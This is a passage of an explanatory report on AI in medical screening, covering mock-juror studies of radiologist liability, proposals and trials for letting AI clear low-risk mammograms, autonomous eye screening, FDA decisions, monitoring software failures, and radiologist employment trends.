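Courts as well as employers may penalise clinicians who disagree with an AI tool. Few real cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked the public to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, who read about one radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether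 the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

The same team used the brain case again in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist had found no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it without the AI and then again with it. The researchers call this a "double read", although only one radiologist was involved. Participants decided whether he had met his duty of care.

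| Experiment | What the mock jurors read about the brain scan | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| First | The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| First | The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| First | The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its clear results were wrong | about 33% |
| First | The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| Second | The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
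| Second | The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

In the second experiment, the share of jurors siding with the patient differed by 22 percentage points between one reading and two (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). With two readings, it was close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment. The mistake and the harm were the same in both versions of the second experiment, so the jurors were responding to how the radiologist had worked.

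AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a radiologist who reads a scan only once may seem to be passively deferring to the AI. That does not fit this case, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's warning. Jurors may instead have thought that one reading was too little after a warning, or given him credit for forming an opinion before he saw the warning. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because the second version added both an extra reading and an independent first opinion.

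A hospital should be cautious about changing its procedures based on this result. The participants judged a short written case online, without hearing experts or discussing it with other jurors. The case also involved an emergency patient, not someone attending routine screening. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. That question is more relevant to screening, because the tool clears most people. Michael Bernstein, who led both experiments, acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and leaves each practice to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

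Jurors may be harsher on a radiologist who contradicts AI because they overestimate its accuracy. Bernstein calls this "magical thinking", and the first experiment gives this explanation some support, since people became more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate.

### The safety of agreeing

Other experiments tested whether a doctor is legally safer when the AI agrees with her. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used an invented case of a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

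Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. But a doctor who rejected that advice also gave a non-standard dose, so this comparison mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of the dose. Their results are more informative when grouped by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
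|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In all six comparisons, the average rating for the same dose was higher when the AI had agreed, although two of the differences could easily be due to chance. The effect was largest among German physicians judging a non-standard dose. This matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. However, the physicians in the study came from four academic hospitals and may not judge as experienced court experts would.

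The American results closely match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment that used the same case and recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020. This agreement makes a chance result less likely, but both experiments concern a single treatment decision, not a screening test.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. But their result also means that agreeing with the tool gives doctors some legal protection, even when the patient receives the same care either way. That is less welcome for anyone who wants doctors to review AI critically.

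### Blame for following and blame for rejecting

*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) summarises a paper by Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes. According to the paper, a doctor who rejects a correct output may face an allegation of negligence, while one who follows a wrong output may become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim about a system she does not control and may barely understand.

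Sánchez traces the doctor's dilemma to malpractice law, which defines negligence as a departure from customary care. Using AI is not yet customary in most of medicine, so a doctor who follows a wrong output cannot simply appeal to common practice. But if a doctor ignores an AI result that is in the patient's record, a lawyer can ask why.

Radiologists seem to face a greater legal risk when they wrongly disagree with the AI than when they wrongly agree with it. In Brown University's experiment, half of the jurors sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, compared with nearly three quarters when the AI had caught it and the radiologist had not. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to agree with the tool, especially when it flags something.

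In the example of 10,000 people, a radiologist who recalled everyone the tool flagged could never be accused of rejecting a correct flag, but 199 of the 255 people she recalled would be healthy. Grayson Baird, who worked on the juror experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. Two of the Munich radiologists described the same legal pressure to accept the tool's flags.

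Stored AI results could strengthen this pressure. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's marks permanently with the images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. A stored mark shows jurors where the abnormality was and that the radiologist had been warned.

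Sánchez cites an opinion article from September 2026 in which Daniel Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has also received referrals about misuse of AI. Sánchez does not say how many claims there are or whether any involve screening, and a claim does not prove negligence.

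Claims involving AI are probably a tiny share of the total, since Solicitors Journal's *NHS Resolution faces rising clinical claims* counts 15,236 new clinical claims in 2025/26. But a small number at this stage is weak evidence that AI causes little harm. In Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit came more than 10 years after ultrasound was introduced, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI. In screening, a missed cancer may also take years to be discovered.

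### Who answers to the patient

The best reason to keep a clinician formally responsible is to give the patient someone to turn to. A named doctor can explain the decision, correct it and answer to a regulator. In England, NHS Resolution confirms in its guidance that its indemnity schemes cover care involving AI, so the patient can also expect compensation if a claim succeeds.

A claim against the software's maker may be harder than one against the clinician. NHS Resolution says that the manufacturer may be liable under product liability law if an AI system fails or malfunctions. But Phillips reports that software on its own does not count as a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. AI built into a physical product would be covered by the same rules as the rest of that product. The Law Commission plans to review this law. Until the law changes, removing the clinician's responsibility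 could leave some patients with a claim that is harder to bring.

Liu and Wu's results on calibration suggest that responsibility may also make clinicians more careful. Radiologists disagree about sharing responsibility. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

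A clinician's signature can hide who made the decision. Janhonen and colleagues argue that when a tool replaces a decision but its makers present it as support, nobody can properly assign responsibility for the consequences. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 20 seconds for each mammogram with a low score, and she misses a cancer. The record will show her error but may not mention the manager who set the pace or the company that set the scoring threshold, so the hospital may retrain her and leave the pace and threshold unchanged.

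Both arguments can be right, because a clinician's responsibility protects patients only as far as the clinician can influence the decision. It is reasonable to hold the GP responsible for checking the patient's identity and acting on symptoms, but not for the accuracy of a retinal grade that he cannot check. The organisation that chose the program and the manufacturer that supplied it should answer for that accuracy.

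Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and give a reason beyond the AI having made it. A radiologist can do this by describing what she saw on the image. The GP could write only that the program had graded the photograph, which would at least make clear that no person had graded it.

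## Should AI clear some patients without a clinician?

If a doctor's signature adds nothing to a tool's clear result, a hospital could drop the signature and let the result stand. People who propose this usually want it only for scans that the tool scores as low risk, with clinicians still reading the rest. Their argument has four premises:

1. On the scans it scores as low risk, the tool misses no more disease than readers do.
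2. A clinician who reviews those scans finds too little to justify the cost.
3. The time saved does more good for other patients.
4. If the tool starts to fail, the people running the programme can notice and stop it.

The argument depends on all four. If nobody used the saved time well, some patients would go undiagnosed for no gain. If nobody could notice a failure, the tool could become less accurate without anyone knowing.

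The argument becomes stronger if its defenders give up part of the first premise and admit that the tool will miss a few cancers a reader would have found. They can then argue that readers will prevent more harm by spending their time elsewhere.

### Mitchell Katz's proposal and the replies

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the 11 public hospitals of New York City. On 25 March 2026 he told a panel of hospital executives that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, he made a narrower concrete suggestion that AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. He expected "major savings" and better access to breast screening, and asked the other executives whether they should press New York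 State to allow it. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, said the change would be a "game-changer".

Since American hospitals rarely use double reading, no clinician would look at the scans that AI cleared.

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading would "immediately result in patient harm and death". He is very probably right that some women would come to harm. But some also come to harm when radiologists do the reading, and he did not compare the harm in each case or consider patients who might benefit from the time radiologists would save.

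Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, challenged the promised savings. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that, by his figures, radiology staff cost less than 1% of a $9.2 billion budget, and the department expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, under 8% of that deficit, before paying for any software. Clearing some mammograms would save only a fraction of that. This is a good answer to Katz's financial case, but it does not address the argument about radiologists' time.

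A third reply, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, is by Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist who works for the software company Rad AI. He argues that radiologists interpret a finding in light of the patient's history and earlier scans, which takes judgement that AI lacks. That matters less for a screening mammogram than for a scan of a sick patient, because the only decision is whether to recall a woman who has no symptoms. He also warns that without a radiologist, the hospital, the provider and the software company could dispute who is responsible for an error. But a law or a contract could settle liability before AI clears any patients alone, so this risk isn't a reason to rule the practice out. Seth himself thinks that AI will probably be able to interpret images alone one day.

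### Where a figure of 99.97% can come from

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network north of New York City, said on the panel that a negative AI result is wrong "only about 3 times out of 10,000" for women who are not at high risk. Radiology Business cites no study for this claim, so readers can't check which women it covers, which cancers count as misses or how long the women were followed.

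The figure also needs a baseline. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, clearing everyone would already be right 99.4% of the time.

Norwegian data show how a figure like Lubarsky's can arise, although nothing shows that he used them. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 women, in whom the screening programme had found 688 cancers. A program later scored their images and gave 55,150 of the women a score of 5 or less. Only 15 of the 688 cancers were in this group. If the program had cleared only these women, 2.7 in every 10,000 clear results would have been wrong, so 99.97% would again have been right.

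However, this calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it leaves out interval cancers, which the radiologists missed too. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of a sample with many added cancers, low-scoring scans contained 1.6% of the cancers found at screening but 24.3% of the interval cancers. The table applies the 24.3% share to a Swedish rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women to estimate roughly what a full count would give.

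| Who receives a clear result | Cancers counted as misses | Clear results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Every woman, without a test | All, at 6 per 1,000 | 99.4% |
| Norwegian women with low AI scores | Those found at screening | 99.97% |
| Norwegian women with low AI scores | Those found at screening and interval cancers | about 99.9% |
| Swedish women whom double reading did not recall | Interval cancers | about 99.8% |

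The last two rows do not show that AI beats two radiologists, because women with low scores are less likely to have cancer, whoever reads their scans, and the Swedish row includes women of every risk level. A fair comparison has to use the same women. Among the Norwegian women with low scores, both the radiologists and the program would have missed roughly 43 interval cancers, but the program would also have missed the other 15 cancers, which the radiologists found.

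The first premise can hardly be true if taken literally. A tool that clears a scan has found nothing on it, so a radiologist who reads the same scan can only find as much or more. A better version of the premise is that AI may help radiologists find more cancers on the remaining scans than the programme misses on the cleared ones.

An AI that is almost always right when it clears a scan can still raise many false alarms. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* describes an American study led by Iris Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 99.8% to 99.9% of clear results were correct for both AI and radiologists (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). But on standard digital mammograms, AI would have recalled at least 14% of women, compared with 7.2% for radiologists. Katz's plan avoids much of this problem by having radiologists check the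 abnormal scans.

### What the Swedish trial tested

The strongest evidence that AI can take over some mammogram reading is the randomised MASAI trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In its AI group, only the scans with the highest risk score had two readers. The results are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

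| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the method met that standard, though the lower rate could still be due to chance.

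The trial could not rule out an 18% increase in interval cancers, which would mean about 3 more per 10,000 women screened. In the Norwegian data, leaving low-scoring scans unread would have missed 1.5 cancers per 10,000 women screened. Even a trial this large could therefore fail to detect an increase in missed cancers as large as the one in dispute.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light at the next screening, still later, or never. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

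The number of readings matters most to the argument about clearing patients without a clinician. Radiologists averaged 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group, and at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader for most women, but it cannot show what happens when no radiologist reads a scan. New York's hospitals usually have no second reader to replace.

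Denmark's experience has the same limit, because a radiologist still saw every woman's images. RSNA reports that with AI, one radiologist read 66.9% of scans and two read the rest. Detection was higher than before AI, and there were fewer false alarms.

An earlier Swedish study came closer to testing AI alone. Karin Dembrower and colleagues found that AI did about as well as two radiologists, and her co-author Fredrik Strand told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in that study also read the scans, without seeing the AI's results. The researchers could therefore work out what the AI would have flagged alone, but no woman's screening relied on AI alone.

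### EDITH and a Spanish trial that went further

The EDITH trial, which invited its first women in November 2026, will also have at least one expert read every scan. It plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 British screening centres, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The researchers randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three methods. On some days two experts read each scan, as usual. On others one expert reads it and AI then acts as the second reader. On the remaining days AI assesses the scans first, then one expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood. Cases with a very high likelihood always go to arbitration. Women who object to AI can opt out and have two experts read their scans without it, according to the University of Warwick's *Information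 for the public*.

The researchers will count either AI method as a success on detection if it finds at least 1 more cancer per 1,000 women, and they will accept up to 2 more recalls per 1,000. They will do the main analysis before they know how many interval cancers occurred. Recruitment should end in November 2028, and the British programme screens women every three years, so a full count of interval cancers cannot be ready before late 2031.

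EDITH will not use AI alone to clear anyone, but it could show how many cancers would be missed that way. On the days when AI comes first, the researchers can count the cancers that the single expert finds on scans AI rated low risk. If half of the 220,000 women in that group have such scans and the Norwegian rate applies, there should be about 30. However, the experts will know the AI's assessment and may search less carefully because of it, as the Nottingham readers seem to have done, so the count could be too low.

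A Spanish trial of 31,301 women tested clearing more directly, using the same software as the Swedish trial. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared double reading with a method in which AI alone cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

The AI method cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Both increases came from standard mammograms. On layered, three-dimensional images, detection and recalls stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%.

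This is the best support so far for the programme-wide version of the first premise. But ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, explains in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every scan went through both methods, so double reading protected the women whom AI would have cleared. The cancers that both methods missed will appear only with time.

Clearing scans also cannot have caused the gain in detection, because AI finds no cancers on the scans it clears. The gain came from the other third of scans, which radiologists read with AI support. A programme could provide that support and also have one person read each low-risk scan. It would then find at least as many cancers, but it would take more work.

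### What readers find on low-risk scans

The second premise is easier to defend. In Norway, even a single reader who recognised all 15 cancers in the low-scoring scans would have had to read about 3,700 of those scans for each cancer she found. Assuming a minute per scan, that is 61 hours of work. Among the higher-scoring scans, she would have found about one cancer an hour.

Reading low-risk scans also causes false alarms. In the Norwegian sample with added cancers, these scans accounted for 15 of the cancers found at screening and 219 of the false positives. Ordinary screening, where cancers are rarer, would produce even more false alarms for each cancer. HealthITAnalytics' *Deep learning tool may reduce false-positives in screening mammography* describes a simulation on one set of American data, in which removing the 41.6% of scans with very low scores would have cut recalls by 31.1% and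 biopsies of harmless tissue by 7.4%.

Whether this is too little to justify the cost depends on what people will pay. Finding one cancer among the low-scoring scans takes 61 hours of reading, which costs about $18,000 if a radiologist's time costs $300 an hour. Many people would pay that to find a cancer early, though some of these cancers would never have caused harm and others would still have been treatable at the next screening. The claim that it is too little is more convincing where radiologists are so scarce that spending those hours on low-scoring scans makes other patients wait that much longer.

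The number of cancers missed also depends on where a programme sets the cut-off for clearing scans. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* summarises an older study that calculated how many screen-detected cancers would be missed if nobody read the lowest-scoring scans. None would be missed if the lowest-scoring 60% went unread, 0.3% at 70% and 2.6% at 80%. Moving from 70% to 80% adds far more missed cancers than moving from 60% to 70%, but it saves as much reading, so a hospital under financial pressure has a reason to do it.

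In a 2024 trial, physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4, a language model, and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. At first glance, these results seem to support the idea that clinicians add little to a good program. Sánchez calls the trial the only randomised one of open-ended diagnosis that compared physicians with and without such a model.

This result has little bearing on screening, however. The physicians had to turn a long, unstructured account of a patient into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, whereas a screening reader looks at an image and answers one question, nearly always with a no. The physicians' weakness was making poor use of a model that was usually right. A reader of low-risk scans needs to find the rare cancer that the tool has missed, and a score of 92% on written cases does not measure that ability.

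The later experiments with German medical students and with physicians who had taken a course on AI did not involve screening either.

Hospitals can also underestimate what a review would find. The Norwegian radiologists read without AI and found 15 cancers in low-scoring scans, or 2.7 per 10,000. In Germany, where most radiologists could see the "normal" tag first, they found 1.3 per 10,000 tagged scans. Different software and cut-offs may explain the difference. But if radiologists search less after seeing a low score, showing them the score makes their review less effective, and a hospital could then wrongly conclude that the review is useless.

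### Where the saved time would go

Katz spoke mainly of saving money, which fits poorly with the third premise. If a hospital employs fewer radiologists, it has no spare hours to give to other patients, so it has to choose how much of the benefit to take as money and how much as radiologists' time.

According to Radiology Business (2026), the time American patients wait for a scan to be interpreted has more than doubled in a decade, and researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute think that radiologists have probably reached their maximum capacity. AJMC reports that Jessie Gommers, who led the latest analysis of the Swedish trial, said AI could free radiologists for other clinical work and perhaps shorten waiting times. NHS England hopes that EDITH's methods could free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. None of the breast trials measured whether other patients benefited.

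Extra recalls use up some of the time that AI saves. In the Spanish trial, the AI method saved about 1,270 readings per 1,000 women but led to 7 more recalls. If a reading takes a minute and a recall appointment takes an hour of a radiologist's time, the programme saves about 21 hours on readings and uses 7 of them on the extra recalls. The net saving is about 14 hours, a third less than the saving on readings alone.

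AI can also speed up care without clearing anyone. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes how an American hospital that serves many poorer patients used a free program called Mirai to pick out women at high risk. HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* reports that the program selected 525 of more than 4,100 women, and that radiologists read their scans immediately. It also reports that the wait for further tests fell from several weeks to about an hour and that, among women who had cancer, the average time to a biopsy fell from over two months to under ten days. Katz's hospitals serve similar patients and could try this now without any change in the law on who may read a mammogram.

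### Eye screening without a specialist

AI has been used to clear patients in screening for diabetic eye disease. Sánchez describes the first pivotal trial, in which an autonomous program examined 900 people with diabetes. The program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and no specialist checked its results at the clinic. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program, making it the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

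Many people with diabetes do not see an eye specialist every year, so the alternative to screening by a program is often no examination. A program that misses 13 of every 100 people with the disease could therefore still find more cases than a specialist. Suppose 100 patients have eye damage. If only 60 keep their appointment with a specialist who recognises 95% of cases, she finds 57. If 80 have a photograph taken at their usual clinic and the program detects 87.2% of cases, it finds about 70.

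The program would also save specialists a lot of time. With the accuracy and disease rate that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues reported in 2026, it would refer about 193 of every 1,000 people tested, so specialists would see those people instead of all 1,000. More than half of those referred would have the disease.

The third premise is therefore much stronger for eye screening than for mammograms. The retinal program can bring a test to people who would otherwise go without one. A woman who has a mammogram has already travelled to a clinic where staff have taken the images, and AI only changes who reads them. It would improve access to breast screening only if the shortage of readers, rather than of machines, staff or appointments, kept women from being screened.

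Failures are also easier to notice in eye screening, because the disease is more common. At the rate in the study by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, an expert who rechecked 1,000 cleared photographs would find about 11 missed cases. A radiologist would have to reread about 39,000 low-scoring Norwegian mammograms to find the same number.

### What regulators allow

American regulators have accepted AI alone for diabetic eye disease but have been cautious about radiology. On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused a request, made on behalf of Harrison.ai, to exempt some radiology programs from 510(k) review. This review requires a company to show, before selling a device, that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The proposal would have let any company with one cleared detection program launch similar ones without this review, as Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence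 firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* explains.

The FDA justified its denial by citing differences in performance between devices, the risks of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It suggested that companies instead use change control plans, which describe future updates in advance, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

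The decision concerned programs that mark, assess or sort images for a radiologist, not programs that read scans on their own. But it still bears on the fourth premise. If the FDA does not trust monitoring after sale to replace testing before sale when a radiologist still reads the scan, it is unlikely to trust it more when no person reads the scan.

The FDA is still authorising AI devices. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a consultancy's count, lists 86 authorised between April and June 2026, including 59 for radiology. Only two of the 86 created new categories of device, one for neurological classification and one for assessing burns, and neither created a regulatory route for clearing mammograms without a radiologist.

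Katz would also need more than a change in New York's rules, because under the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act, every mammogram report must name the physician who interpreted the mammogram.

European law is more permissive. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, for a program that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The AI Act's rules on human oversight, which do not yet apply, will not require a clinician to look at every image.

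### Noticing when the tool fails

Two American radiology organisations, the ACR and the RSNA, raised the main objection to the fourth premise years before Katz's proposal. They argued in a letter to the FDA that hospitals use very different scanners and settings, and that nobody had a dependable way to make sure a program stayed accurate over time (summarised in Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

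Such changes do happen. When researchers ran Google's mammography program at 12 English sites without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the program's cut-off had to change, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. This partly supports the fourth premise, because the researchers found the problem before it could harm anyone.

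Some failures are much harder to see than a shift in scores. Suppose a program flags 100 of every 1,000 women, including 5 of the 6 who have cancer. If an update makes it miss 3 of those 5, it will flag 97 women instead of 100, a drop that nobody would find unusual.

Interval cancers would eventually reveal such a failure, but they take years to appear and their number varies by chance. At the Swedish rate, a programme that screens 100,000 women should expect about 176, but the count would often be at least 13 higher or lower. In Norway, leaving low-scoring scans unread would have missed about 15 cancers per 100,000 women. If an update doubled that to 30, the extra 15 would be hard to tell from chance variation, even if all of them appeared as interval cancers.

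Clearing scans by AI alone also removes the best warning of a failure. Researchers know that the Norwegian program would have missed 15 cancers only because radiologists also read the scans and the results could be compared. If radiologists stop reading these scans, nobody can update that figure, and the hospital has to assume it still holds.

A programme could avoid this by having radiologists read a random tenth of the low-scoring scans without seeing the score, provided it screened enough women. On the Norwegian figures, the sample from 100,000 women a year would contain one or two cancers, too few to show that the software had begun to miss twice as many. The English programme does about 2.1 million screenings a year, so its sample would contain about 32 cancers, and a rise to 63 would be obvious. A national programme could therefore meet the fourth premise, but a group of 11 hospitals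 probably could not unless it pooled its results with many others that used the same software.

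## Are screening clinicians losing their jobs?

AI can take over part of a clinician's work without eliminating any jobs. A tool may assess images that people used to read, and clinicians may then spend less time on screening, but jobs are lost only if hospitals employ fewer people.

Reducing the number of readings does not necessarily reduce the number of jobs. If the tool takes over the easiest images, removing half of the readings saves less than half of the work. Checking the tool's results also takes time. A hospital that saves hours can use them to clear a backlog or see other patients, but it can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire.

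Trials have shown that AI can reduce the number of readings clinicians do, but there is much less evidence that it has reduced their hours. The number of radiologists is still growing in Britain and is likely to grow in the United States.

### Hinton's forecast of 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised people to stop training radiologists. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. According to Fortune (2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would be better at radiologists' tasks within five years, or ten at most.

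Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice could be wrong even if AI did learn to read scans better than people. British radiologists who finished training between 2021 and 2025 took 5.8 years on average. If Britain had stopped training radiologists in 2016, the supply of new ones would have ended around 2022, in the middle of a decade in which the shortage more than doubled.

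In 2025 Hinton said that his prediction had been only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview, quoted at length in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said he had been wrong because he had not expected cheaper and faster reading to lead to more scans. He had also pictured all radiologists as being like a former student of his, who interpreted scans all day and never talked to patients.

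Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists doing other work and advising on difficult cases (Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026)).

### Employment in the United States and Britain

The United States had 28,700 radiologist jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*. The bureau projects 29,600 in 2035, a rise of 3%, the same as for all occupations. *This job has become the ultimate case study*, a February 2026 article by Eadicicco, cited 5% growth for radiology from an earlier projection. The bureau now projects 5% growth for the technologists who operate the scanners, but not for the radiologists who read the images.

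Employers still struggle to fill imaging jobs. Eadicicco also reports that the job site Indeed had more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that employers in the San Francisco Bay Area made about one hire for every four advertisements for radiologic technologists over the past year. Jones runs career programmes at a university hospital there and has an interest in recruiting trainees. Technologists take the images, so a shortage of them does not show that AI has had no effect on the jobs of the clinicians who read them.

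Britain has better data because every radiology department responded to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The number of full-time-equivalent consultant radiologists grew by 4.3% in 2025 and by an average of 3.9% a year over five years. The number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year. The college estimates that the country is 2,313 consultants short, or 32% of the number it needs, and forecasts a shortage of 40% by 2030.

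The college campaigns for more radiologists, and its shortage figure depends on its own estimate of how many are needed. The growth in consultant numbers comes from a count, so it is stronger evidence than the shortage figure that AI has not yet reduced the total.

Breast radiology is growing more slowly. In November 2026 the college's president, Stephen Harden, told reporters that the breast workforce had grown by an average of only 2% over the previous five years and that more than a fifth of its members were due to retire by 2030 (LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*). The number of women invited for breast screening rose by 10% in 2024/25 alone.

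AI does not seem to have saved British radiologists much time so far. Three quarters of departments use it, but of those that introduced AI to raise productivity in 2025, 61% saw no effect and 28% saw an improvement. One radiologist told the college that AI slowed down their stroke reports because they often disagreed with its result and had to explain why. These are opinions rather than measured hours. Spanish radiologists describe a similar problem in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*. One of them, Álvaro Palazón, thinks AI creates more work than it saves, for example when it mistakes a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour.

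### Actual job cuts and plans for them

National totals can hide cuts at individual hospitals. Montefiore Medical Center in New York laid off 12 nurses in 2026, and their union blamed AI software, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). These nurses handled insurance appeals rather than screening. A union member writes in Bronx Times' *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that’s not good for patients* that they read patients' charts and wrote appeals when insurers refused to pay for care, and that two doctors and the software took over the work.

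This is evidence that a hospital cut clinical posts when it bought AI, although the account comes from the union's side. It has limited relevance to screening because the nurses' work was handling documents, which has no legal requirement like the one that a physician interpret each mammogram.

Employers' plans are weaker evidence of job losses than actual cuts. Mitchell Katz, a hospital executive, has proposed using fewer radiologists in New York, but the law would have to change first. Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" radiology practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient. A practice could use that efficiency to read more scans with the same staff, so the claim does not show that any radiologist has lost a job.

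### How quickly new work uses up the saved time

Suppose screening takes up 30% of a department's reading time and AI removes 44% of those readings, as in the Swedish trial. If all readings take equally long, the department saves about 13% of its reading time:

time saved = 30% × 44% = 13%

If demand for all kinds of reading grows by 8% a year, the remaining 87% becomes 94% after one year and 101% after two, so new work uses up all the saved time in just under two years.

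The result is very different for a unit that only does screening, or if demand grows slowly.

| Share of reading time spent on screening | Growth in demand per year | Time until new work uses up the saving | Reading time needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 1.8 years | 28% more |
| 30% | 2% | 7 years | 4% less |
| 100% | 8% | 7.5 years | 18% less |
| 100% | 2% | 29 years | 38% less |

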